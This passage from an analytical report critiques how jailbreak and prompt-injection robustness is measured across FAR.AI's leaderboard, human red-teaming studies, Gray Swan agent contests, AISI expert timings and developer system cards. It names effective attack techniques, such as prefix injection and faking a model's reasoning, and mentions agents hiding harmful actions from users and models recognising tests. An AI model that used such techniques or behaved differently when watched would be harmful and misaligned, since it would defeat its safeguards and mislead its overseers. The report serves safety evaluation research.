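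The modelled costs for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. The totals of 448 and 249 depend on how many attacks of each kind FAR.AI chose to run, so the separate rates are more informative. Many of the successful attacks share building blocks, so there are fewer separate weaknesses than the 448 universal jailbreaks.

The headline costs come from two different calculations. The $58 and $278 are averages: FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 comes from a model of an attacker who screens candidates cheaply, confirms the promising ones with about 100 attempts each, and stops at the first that works:

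expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

When no candidate works, the average is undefined, so FAR.AI sets the number of successes in its formula to three, the most that is compatible with finding none at 95% confidence. The resulting bound is $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and area without a success, even though the formula includes the price of using each model, so it looks like a common ceiling rather than a separate estimate for each combination.

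FAR.AI describes the gap between the models as more than a hundredfold. With modelled costs throughout, the lower bound for Claude Fable 5 is 24 to 139 times the cost of breaking Grok or Gemini, depending on the model and area. With average spending throughout, it would be a third of what FAR.AI spent on the random search. If FAR.AI spent as much on Claude Fable 5 as its figures imply for Gemini (18 × $278, or about $5,000), the bound would be about $1,700, or 29 times Grok's $58. The order of the models never changed when FAR.AI varied the assumptions of its cost model, so the ranking is much better supported than the size of the gap.

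The choice of measure also affects comparisons between areas. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in cyber, its weakest area, but the modelled cost is $206, the highest of the four areas in which Grok failed. The model discounts near-duplicates and attacks that barely pass the 75% threshold, which may explain the reversal. FAR.AI also claims in the announcement that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every area, which conflicts with the technical report's finding of no universal jailbreak in biology. Most of the random attacks that succeeded were universal in only one area.

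All these figures are averages, and an attacker needs only one success. At Grok's rate of 6.3%, an attacker would need 16 random attacks on average to succeed once, but would have an even chance of succeeding within 11. The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

### What finding none implies

By the 3/*n* rule, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks imply with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such attacks are universal jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The bound applies to combinations of the same 67 building blocks, drawn in the same way. There are more than 100 million combinations, so a 0.3% rate would still mean over 300,000 working attacks. At that rate, an attacker drawing at random would have a 5% chance of finding one within 17 tries. The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound on the average cost, and an individual attacker could pay less.

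The bound is much weaker for new kinds of attack. FAR.AI built all its attacks around 23 core strategies, the components that carry the harmful request. If whether an attack succeeded depended mainly on its core strategy, the test would in effect contain 23 observations rather than 1,000, and the upper bound for a new strategy would be about 13%. That bound would hold only if the new strategy resembled a random draw from the same source as the others.

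The random search's success rate is not an upper bound for an attacker who chooses attacks well. On Gemini, the 95% interval for random attacks was 1.1% to 2.8%, yet the expert achieved 46% with the same building blocks. The expert's 500 failures on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol add useful evidence, but they reflect the choices of one person, who did not tailor the attacks to either model. FAR.AI also excluded adaptive attacks, partly because of their cost, and acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

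The zeros in biology are less certain than those in cyber because the judge misses more successes in biology. At the evaluators' 33% miss rate for biology, an attack that worked on all 72 goals would score about 48, below the 54 needed to count as universal. At their 11.4% miss rate for cyber, it would score about 64. The miss rate cannot be that high for every biology attack, since the same procedure found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the judge could have missed enough successes on the newer models for some universal jailbreaks to go uncounted.

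A model can also have no universal jailbreaks and still give harmful answers to some requests. Franco's tree search succeeded on about 5% of goals against Claude Fable 5. An attacker who wants one particular answer does not need a method that works on 75% of goals.

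## Human exercises and public competitions

FAR.AI's expert found universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro far more often than a random search that used the same building blocks, so a technique's success rate can depend heavily on who uses it. In most human exercises, participants choose their own techniques and often their own goals, and they stop when they like. A raw success rate for role-play therefore reflects not only how well role-play works, but also who used it, what they asked for and how long they kept trying.

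Feffer and colleagues reviewed earlier red-teaming exercises and found that participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some exercises paid a fixed fee and others offered prizes.

### Crowdworkers against twelve models

Ganguli and colleagues carried out the first large statistical study of a human exercise. They paid 324 US crowdworkers to chat with an AI assistant and make it behave badly. The assistant ran on one of twelve models, which came in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

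- Plain: a language model with no safety measures.
- Prompted: the same model, shown 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- Rejection sampling: the prompted model writes 16 responses, and a second model, called a preference model, picks the two least harmful.
- RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback): further training teaches the model to write responses that the preference model scores highly.

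The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had, so better attackers could not seek out weaker models. Workers still chose their own topics and methods, so the random assignment supports comparisons between models but not between techniques. Of the 38,961 attacks, 17,739 targeted the prompted 52B model, because the team needed those conversations to train the preference model. An average over all the attacks would therefore give the prompted 52B model nearly half the weight.

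At each turn, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one, so every attack had two chances per turn. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and by these ratings about 35% of attacks succeeded. The preference model also scored every response, and the analysis used the worst score in each conversation.

Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Among the reviewers and the original attacker, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 with the ratings reduced to success or failure. Excluding the attacker raised the second figure to 0.55. A success rate based on one person's ratings would therefore depend a good deal on the rater.

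According to the preference model's scores, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made little difference to the other three types. The example conversations gave no clear protection. Rejection sampling was the most robust type overall, though the researchers thought this was partly because it gave evasive answers.

The attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with model size for any model type. This weakens the result for RLHF, because the researchers had trained those models to maximise the same preference score they later used to measure safety. A larger model might score higher without being correspondingly less harmful to people. Reviewers' ratings at all three sizes would help to settle the question, but the reviewers read only conversations with the 52B models.

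Safety training has since become routine, so the plain models no longer resemble a typical commercial chatbot. The attacks have changed too. Anthropic's staff found that role-play worked on the RLHF model, but the crowdworkers' data included no role-play attacks and no requests for malicious code. Even a large dataset can miss an important technique if no participant thinks of it.

### Two competitions against agents

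Recent public competitions have targeted AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. Participants tried to make agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. They could attack directly in the chat or indirectly, by planting instructions in material the agent would read.

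*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor competition that allowed only indirect attacks. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final response.

| | 2025 contest | 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
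| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | 3.2% |

The contests used different scenarios and different definitions of success, so the similar rates in the last row do not mean that agents were about as vulnerable in both years. Gray Swan held further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If each round had new scenarios, as Dziemian and colleagues planned, comparing their rates requires the same caution.

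Zou and colleagues give an overall success rate of 12.7%, nearly four times the figure in the table. They divide by user sessions, and one session can apparently include several attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all 271,588 attempts, but players saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Of those, 12.8% succeeded. The other 204,000 or so count as failures, although no judge assessed them. Most probably were failures, since players stood to win money by submitting a success. Judging a random sample of them would show roughly how many successes the players overlooked.

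The 2025 results by type of attack show how misleading a pooled rate can be:

| Rule broken | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Conflicting objectives | 7.0% | None | 7.0% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Across all attacks, agents were less than half as likely to adopt a conflicting objective (a harmful aim that overrides their safety rules) as to take a prohibited action. Under direct attacks, however, they adopted conflicting objectives more often (7.0%) than they took prohibited actions (4.2%). The overall rate for conflicting objectives is low only because nobody used indirect attacks in that category.

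Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones, but the two types may have had different goals. The paper labels its example scenarios by attack type, which suggests that the scenario often determined the type. If so, some of the gap could come from indirect attacks being used in easier scenarios.

### Differences between the models

Claude models were the most robust in 2025, although participants broke every model in every scenario at least once. In 2026, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack worked on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini in all 37.

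Part of that seventeenfold gap comes from the requirement to hide the attack. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus met the other criteria in only 23.7% of such cases, so its 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Measured by harmful actions alone, Gemini was about eight times as vulnerable. This comparison is useful to a company worried about deleted files, because the loss is the same whether or not the agent mentions it.

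Across the 13 models in the 2026 results, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a difficult science test was −0.31, which is not statistically significant in so small a group (*p* = 0.3). Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust, with attack success rates of 0.5% for Opus, 1.0% for Sonnet and 1.3% for Haiku. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than capability. Their result is compatible with the earlier finding about scale by Ganguli and colleagues, who varied model size while keeping the developer and training method the same.

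OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. By then, players had had weeks to practise and collect attacks that worked on other models. Comparing o3 with the other models only on attempts from the same final period would reduce this disadvantage.

### Attacks carried from one model to another

Both teams also tested whether successful attacks worked on other models. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks, taking up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two others. They worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than in the contest because every attack had already succeeded at least once. They show how models respond to proven attacks, but give little information about how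 often a new attack would work.

The collection also includes 344 attacks that had already broken Gemini but only 44 that had broken Opus, and the test reran each attack on the model it had broken. If half of them worked again, they would account for about six points of Gemini's 45% and 0.8 points of Opus's 2.5%. The comparison would be fairer if each model's results excluded the attacks already known to break it.

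The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Zou and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in 2025. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to get past strong safety training. But the contest itself could produce some of this pattern, because players could perfect an attack on an easy model before trying it on Opus. Many of the 44 attacks may have been tried on Opus only because they had already worked elsewhere, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the transfer rates. With 44 attacks, the rates also have a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points, even if the attacks are all independent.

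### Popular techniques and effective ones

Someone has to label what the players did before their techniques can be compared. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,364 conversations by hand, most of them in Italian. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students attacked Minerva 7B, a small open-weight model, and succeeded in 185 conversations (13.6%). The organisers assigned groups of students to tasks, but the students chose their own techniques.

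| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic attacks | Reuses a trigger that a program found earlier | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Data poisoning | Escalates gradually or plants false premises | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Sets up a role, story or harmless pretext | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses emotion, authority or argument | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
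| Cognitive overload | Buries the request in a complicated task | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | Sets other instructions against the safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding | Disguises the text | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | Asks plainly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Role-play was the most common component of combined attacks, with 331 uses, but judging by the table, it was not especially effective. Attacks succeeded in 15.1% of conversations that used a technique from the impersonation family, which includes role-play, and in 12.0% (80 of 668) of those that did not. That three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

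Prefix injection, which dictates how the model's answer should begin, was rarer but had one of the highest success rates, at 31.1%. The goal-conflict family it belongs to averaged 11.9%, so a team that defended only against the most popular techniques, or only against the families with the highest averages, would have overlooked it.

The 31.1% comes from 19 successes in about 61 conversations, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from 21% to 44%. Another composite attack, a well-known persona prompt, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, or 31.8%, with an interval from 16% to 53%. These data cannot show which of the two works better. The intervals are also too narrow because the same student often contributed several conversations.

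Most conversations combined techniques, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. The table has 2,457 entries for 1,364 conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues report that the most effective pair was prefix injection with objective juxtaposition, which sets a legitimate aim beside a harmful one. The pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). But prefix injection succeeded in 13 of the 41 conversations that used it without objective juxtaposition (32%), so adding objective juxtaposition had no visible benefit. A regression with a term for each technique could separate their contributions if enough conversations used each one without the other.

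One unusually easy task also distorted the totals. Students who tried to get around an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt succeeded 48% of the time. If a technique worked 10% of the time on ordinary tasks and 48% of the time on the easy one, and a fifth of its uses were on the easy one, its overall rate would be 17.6%. That would rank it first among the families that people devised themselves. Comparing techniques within each task and then averaging the tasks with equal weights corrects for this, but it leaves very few conversations for many combinations of technique and task.

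The 2026 contest had far more data but less reliable labels. A language model tagged the attempts, and the team reduced the tags to 27 strategies, with about four per attempt. The strategies' success rates ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3%. The most common strategy, giving a plausible reason for the harmful action, appeared in 138,511 attempts and succeeded 3.5% of the time. The most effective strategy, faking the target model's own reasoning, succeeded 4.3% of the time but appeared in a tenth as many attempts.

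Because the labels overlap, 21 of the 27 strategies have a success rate above the contest's overall 3.2%. Attempts with more labels count more often in the table, and they also succeeded slightly more often. Successful attempts had about 4.3 labels each, compared with 4.0 for all attempts. A strategy with a success rate of 3.5% is therefore close to average.

### Correcting for what players choose

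Incentives affect which attacks appear in the data. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers for every five conversations, and some workers filled in the same template repeatedly to earn more per hour. The 2025 contest offered prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a target. A prize for total successes encourages players to reuse whatever works, while a prize for new attacks would discourage them from using well-known techniques that still succeed. First-break prizes may draw the best players to the most robust models, which would make those models look weaker. Organisers can publish the prize rules and analyse each phase separately. They can also pay some players a flat fee to try assigned attacks, whether or not the attacks succeed.

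Players tend to move on once an attack works, which can distort the measured success rate in either direction. Suppose every attempt has a 20% chance of success and every player stops at the first success. Pooling all the attempts gives the correct 20%, but averaging the players' individual rates gives about 40%, because anyone who succeeds on the first try has a rate of 100%.

Pooling attempts gives a misleading success rate when goals differ in difficulty. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success on half the goals and a 5% chance on the other half, players need an average of 2 attempts per goal on the first half and 20 on the second. The pooled rate is 2 successes in 22 attempts, or 9%, although a single attempt at a randomly chosen goal succeeds 27.5% of the time. Using only each player's first attempt at each goal avoids both errors, as long as the organisers assign the goals. The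 later attempts can go into a discovery curve.

Dropouts create a false trend in success rates. Imagine a contest in which 80 beginners succeed on 1% of attempts and 20 experts on 6%. If they all make the same number of attempts, the overall success rate in the first week is 2%. If the beginners then quit, the rate in the second week is 6%, and the model appears to have become three times as vulnerable. Comparing the same players in both weeks removes this effect. Organisers should also record which goal each player was working on when they left, since people may give up because a goal is hard.

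A few participants usually make most of the attempts. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, about 15% of the workers made 80% of the attacks, and the top 50 players in the 2026 contest accounted for about 88% of the activity, averaging nearly 4,800 attempts each. If the contest's attempts were independent, its overall rate of 3.2% would have a margin of error of less than 0.1 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.01 between attempts by the same player would widen that margin six- or sevenfold, to nearly half a percentage point.

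A mixed-effects model can include a term for each player that estimates how much better or worse that player is than average. Ganguli and colleagues fitted a related model and found that workers differed considerably in skill. Their main results did not change significantly when they controlled for skill and for the most prolific workers. The player term separates skill from technique only if the same people use several techniques. If only one expert uses a technique, no regression can separate the technique's effect from the expert's skill.

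Copied attacks make the evidence look broader than it is. In the 2026 contest, one player achieved 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models using versions of a single template that presents the situation as a simulation. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates for each pairing of model and scenario, but changing a single character gets past this check. They found the 63 by grouping attacks with similar text. An analyst could treat each group as one cluster, but would have to group the failures in the same way, because removing copies only from the successes would make the success rate too low.

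Organisers should also count exact repeats and record their outcomes. If a player sends the same text 20 times and it works once, keeping only the successful copy turns a 5% success rate into 100%. More generally, organisers need to log every failure, because successful attacks alone don't show how often a technique works. A published collection of successful attacks can still help developers test a model.

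Random assignment prevents most of these problems. Organisers could give each player a series of goals and techniques in random order, with a fixed number of attempts at each, and let people attack freely afterwards. They would use the assigned session to compare known techniques and the free session to find new ones. Some players will switch from their assigned technique to a favourite one. As in a clinical trial, the main analysis should still count those attempts under the assigned technique, because the players who switch are probably the ones for whom it was not working.

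### People against programs

Ganguli and colleagues planned to compare manual and automated red teaming in later work, but their 2022 study used only people. The student exercise does not provide this comparison either. The "automatic attacks" in its table succeeded most often, but students chose when to use these ready-made triggers, and no program searched for attacks on Minerva itself.

FAR.AI's leaderboard comes closer, because it tested random and expert-designed attacks on the same models with the same building blocks and judge. But it compares one person with a program that did not adjust its attacks after failures. An automated search that did so might have narrowed the gap.

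A fair comparison would also have to match the instructions given to human and AI attackers. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people usually begin with an objective and often forbid certain actions, while those for AI attackers usually assign a role and often tell the model to ignore ethical limits. When the researchers gave an AI attacker instructions adapted from human exercises, its first attacks failed, and they had to add an automated search to refine the attacks.

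The result would also depend on whether the two sides are given equal attempts, time or money. Suppose an expert succeeds on 5% of attempts at a goal and makes 20 attempts in an hour, while a program succeeds on 0.5% and makes 1,000. The expert is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, but has a 64% chance of at least one success within the hour, compared with over 99% for the program. Giving them equal budgets could change the order again, because the expert's time and the program's computing have different prices.

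People and automated programs may find different weaknesses even when their success rates are equal. If each achieves 40 of 100 attack goals, together they could achieve between 40 and 80. A developer deciding whether to pay for both needs to know how many goals only one of them achieved, so the study should report results for each goal as well as the two totals.

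## Trends across models and over time

A ranking of models goes out of date with the next release, so researchers have looked for a property that could predict, before any testing, how easily attacks will bypass a new model's guardrails. Capability is the obvious candidate. If greater capability alone made models more resistant to attack, bypass rates would fall without any work on guardrails.

### Capability and robustness

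In its trends report, AISI plotted robustness to attacks from the 2025 agent competition against scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was 0.31 (R² = 0.097), so GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies, of AISI, said of the same data that more capable models "tend to be a bit better".

AISI describes the correlation as minimal, but with so few models, the true correlation could be fairly strong. If the plot includes all 22 models from the competition, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.65. The correlation had the same size and direction among 13 models in the 2026 competition. Pooling the two results as if all 35 models were unrelated would give a *p*-value of about 0.08. Capability may therefore help somewhat, but even a correlation of 0.65 would leave more than half of the variation unexplained.

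AISI attributes most of the remaining differences in robustness to how much effort developers put into their safeguards. This fits its experience of testing systems before and after companies added new layers of protection. But AISI did not plot robustness against any measure of effort, as it did with capability, so it has not tested this explanation in the same way.

### The gap between attacker and target

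Attack success also depends on the attacker's capability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models imitate human red-teamers in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They used these results to derive a curve that predicts the success rate on a given target from the gap in capability.

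This may be consistent with AISI's weak correlation. The competition's attackers were people, and if people are still better at manipulating models than models are at detecting manipulation, few of the target models had reached the point where attack success drops.

The finding implies that if a team tracks automated attacks over time with the same attacking model, that model's success rate will fall as newer targets overtake it, even if a modern attacker would do as well as ever. If the team upgrades the attacker, it also needs to run the new one on the old targets, which Franco did not do when he compared Fable 5 with Fable 5.1.

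The number of pairings also makes the evidence look larger than it is. Twenty-five attackers and 25 targets make 625 pairs, but a claim about targets in general is still based on only 25 targets. An analysis should include terms for the attacker and the target, just as a regression on pooled attempts includes one for the goal.

### Models from the same developer

Targets that share a developer provide less information still. Consider eight invented models:

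| | Capability scores | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A's four models | 50, 55, 60, 65 | 29%, 31%, 31%, 29% |
| Developer B's four models | 75, 80, 85, 90 | 4%, 6%, 6%, 4% |

Across all eight models, the correlation between capability and attack success is −0.91, with a *p*-value of about 0.002. Among each developer's own models, it is zero. The *p*-value assumes eight independent models, but the pattern comes from the difference between two developers, which is effectively two data points, and a straight line fits any two points. Any other difference between A and B, such as a better output filter at B, would correlate with robustness just as well. An analyst can add a term for the developer or compare models only within families, but with so few developers, the interval around the estimate is often very wide.

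Comparisons of open-weight and closed models have the same weakness, because different companies make them. There is still a clear reason to expect a difference. AISI explains that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate filter, and the developer cannot patch the copies. AISI's experts broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well defended closed ones. The summary published with Davies's talk says open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise, but he gave no such figure in the talk. Any ratio would depend on which closed model and which kind of misuse the testers chose.

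### Predicting susceptibility from resemblance

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried to predict a new model's susceptibility to jailbreaks by identifying which already tested models it behaves like, rather than by looking at how capable it is.

They sent the same attack prompts to 82 models from 24 providers and used an embedding model to turn each response into a list of numbers, so that similar responses get similar numbers. The distance between two models is

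distance = √(mean over prompts of (difference between their responses)²)

A standard technique, multidimensional scaling, then places the models on an eight-dimensional map that preserves these distances as closely as possible. To predict a new model's attack success rate, the method combines the rate it has shown on a few prompts with an estimate from its position on the map:

prediction = *w* × (new model's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (estimate from the map)

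Helm and colleagues had complete responses for 79 of the models. They split these at random 200 times, each time fitting the method to 50 models and testing it on the other 29. They calculated each model's true rate from 2,622 prompts, using a keyword rule as the main judge. Each prompt was the last message of a multi-turn attack, sent on its own.

One evaluation measured how well the method identified the most susceptible quarter of models. The score, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.25 for guessing. The method scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50 prompts, which is less than 2% of the full test.

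With 50 prompts, most of that accuracy comes from testing the new model rather than from its resemblance to others. The combined method gave the model's own results an average weight of 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50. It reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, 2.4 with ten and only 0.3 with 50, compared with using those results alone. The map is therefore useful for a first screening, but even the best method, which also included an item response model, was off by an average of 10.8 points with five prompts, too much to rank models with similar rates.

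Random splits also make the task easier than predicting a new model. If a developer has four models among the 79, any one of them in the test group has a 96% chance of having at least one sibling in the training group. Helm and colleagues compared their method with the average rate of a developer's other models, and the combined method beat that average under both judges with five or more prompts, so the map captures more than which developer made a model. Measuring how well the method handles an unfamiliar model would still require holding out whole developers, or training on older models and predicting newer ones.

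Maps built from harmless prompts predicted attack success about as well as maps built from a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues take this to mean that the map reflects a model's general behaviour rather than particular vulnerabilities. If so, the map's predictions may fail for a model that behaves like its neighbours but has a newly discovered weakness.

A repeat of the study used 100 versions of one small Google model that differed only in their system prompts. Success rates ranged from 22% to 80%, another sign of how much the system prompt matters. The method's score with 50 prompts was 0.86.

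### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Tracking whether safeguards are improving requires a measure that still varies when every model eventually fails. AISI still finds a universal jailbreak in every system it tests, but the time its experts need to find one has changed. A developer can also do well against a fixed set of attacks just by blocking known ones, but this isn't enough to do well on expert time, because experts look for new attacks when the old ones stop working.

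These are the times that AISI and Davies have given:

| System tested | Kind of misuse | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system | Biological | 10 minutes |
| A leading system released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | Biological; other | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes |
| Recent models from two providers | Biological | About 30 minutes; about 5 hours |
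| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | 6 hours |

The UK government's "40-fold improvement" is based on the increase from ten minutes to seven hours. According to AISI's account of the two tests, the experts found and applied an already public attack on the earlier system but had to develop a new one for the later system. If the earlier system's developer had patched the public attack before the test, the same model might well have taken hours to break.

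Chance alone can also produce very large ratios when only one time is measured for each model. Suppose the probability of finding a jailbreak in the next minute stays constant throughout a search. For two equally robust models, one time would then be at least 42 times the other about 5% of the time, and a 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to about 1,600. Real searches are probably less random, since experts build on what they learn. Still, AISI would get a far better estimate from several experts working separately. With five per model, the interval would run from the observed ratio divided by 3.7 to the observed ratio multiplied by 3.7.

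The six-hour time for GPT-5.5 comes from tests in spring 2026, described in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. Without an earlier time for cyber misuse under the same conditions, the six hours cannot be read as a slight decline from the seven hours for biological misuse or as a large improvement on the ten minutes for other kinds of request.

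Even within one kind of misuse, how much an expert can achieve in an hour varies. Davies calls expert hours a "pretty rough" measure and says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. Better testers find jailbreaks faster, so the times could stay level while guardrails improve. An expert who leaves an automated attack running overnight may also record very few hours. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

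Cooperation with developers could instead make the times too long. Davies's team reports its attacks to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and helps them fix the weaknesses. The next model may then resist the methods AISI uses most, so that AISI takes longer to break it than an attacker with different methods would.

### OpenAI's two releases

Developers publish their own comparisons in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. If every response that was not a refusal counts as a successful attack, the attack success rate fell from about 41% to 8.5%.

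OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company runs such comparisons:

| Condition | Same for both models? |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes, but attackers wrote them to break earlier GPT models |
| Guardrails | Yes: OpenAI tests the models without the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in production |
| Judge | Apparently, for scores in the same table; OpenAI warns against comparing them with scores from earlier cards |
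| Version | OpenAI may use a later version of the older model than the one it first released |

Most of these conditions are good, and much better than those for comparing figures from two separate cards, where even the definitions change. In a card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured whether the model's output broke the company's policies on a set of difficult conversations. The equivalent measure for Astra also covers the model's actions. Reasoning effort also has to match between the results being compared. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most people use the model that way.

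The main problem is how the prompts are chosen. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of a large pool of attacks, but their weaknesses are unrelated. If a team keeps only the attacks that broke the first model, that model will fail on all of them and the second on about 10%. The second model will appear ten times as safe, although the two are equally vulnerable. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are expected for this reason. In *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the system card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that Astra gets to "move last".

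For half the prompts, OpenAI used an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data. This guards against Astra having simply learned one attacker's style, but Astra still had the advantage of facing attacks aimed at other models. OpenAI could remove that advantage by also generating attacks against Astra and sending them to Sol.

In a second test, attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers instead of using fixed prompts. They get several attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test, against attackers that OpenAI says were quite different from those used in training, though Mowshowitz notes that Astra's score is still far from 100%. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the drop from 41% to 8.5% doesn't reliably show how large it is.

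OpenAI's results for indirect prompt injection, the kind of attack in Gray Swan's 2026 competition, also suggest that the size of the gain depends on the test. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On its internal GPT-Red tests, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or 18-fold. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about threefold. The two tests use different scenarios and units, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the larger gain on the GPT-Red tests is consistent with training against that attacker.

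### Bug bounties

Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5 come from automated tests and a public bug bounty, which invites outsiders to try to break the system. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, automated attackers succeeded in 5.4% of attempts to get Fable 5 to perform offensive cyber tasks, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. The attackers had up to 400 turns and could go back and try again when the model blocked them. Anthropic cautions that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyber operations.

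The bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal one. If the chance of success per hour were constant, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than 333 hours on average. This figure is not comparable to AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5, because an hour of a volunteer's work is not equivalent to an hour of an AISI expert's. Attempts averaged one every 36 seconds, which suggests that many were quick variations or automated.

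The policy that guardrails enforce can also change between releases. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same kinds of risky cyber exchange as Fable 5, but to allow some searches for software vulnerabilities. A judge that still used the old policy would count help with those searches as a failure, and the attack success rate would rise even if the guardrails worked as intended.

### How a fixed test ages

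OpenAI checks that every jailbreak from its earlier testing periods remains blocked. This is sensible because attackers reuse published methods. But once a developer works through a list of known attacks, a test made of those attacks measures how much of the list the developer has covered. A falling bypass rate may then mean that the model blocks more of the listed attacks without being harder to break in other ways.

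Even a secret test can become outdated in this way if it uses known techniques. Defences that stop nearly every attack in a fixed set have often had much higher failure rates against attackers who adapt to them.

Models can also recognise tests. Mowshowitz reports that in simulations of ordinary coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. These were not jailbreak tests, and awareness does not prove that a model behaved differently. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured bypass rate will be lower than its rate in actual use, and this gap may grow from one release to the next.

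OpenAI has retired two earlier prompt-injection tests that had become saturated. This is reasonable, but scores on the old tests can't be compared with scores on their replacements unless some models are tested on both. The two MLCommons releases have the same problem.

### Records from live use

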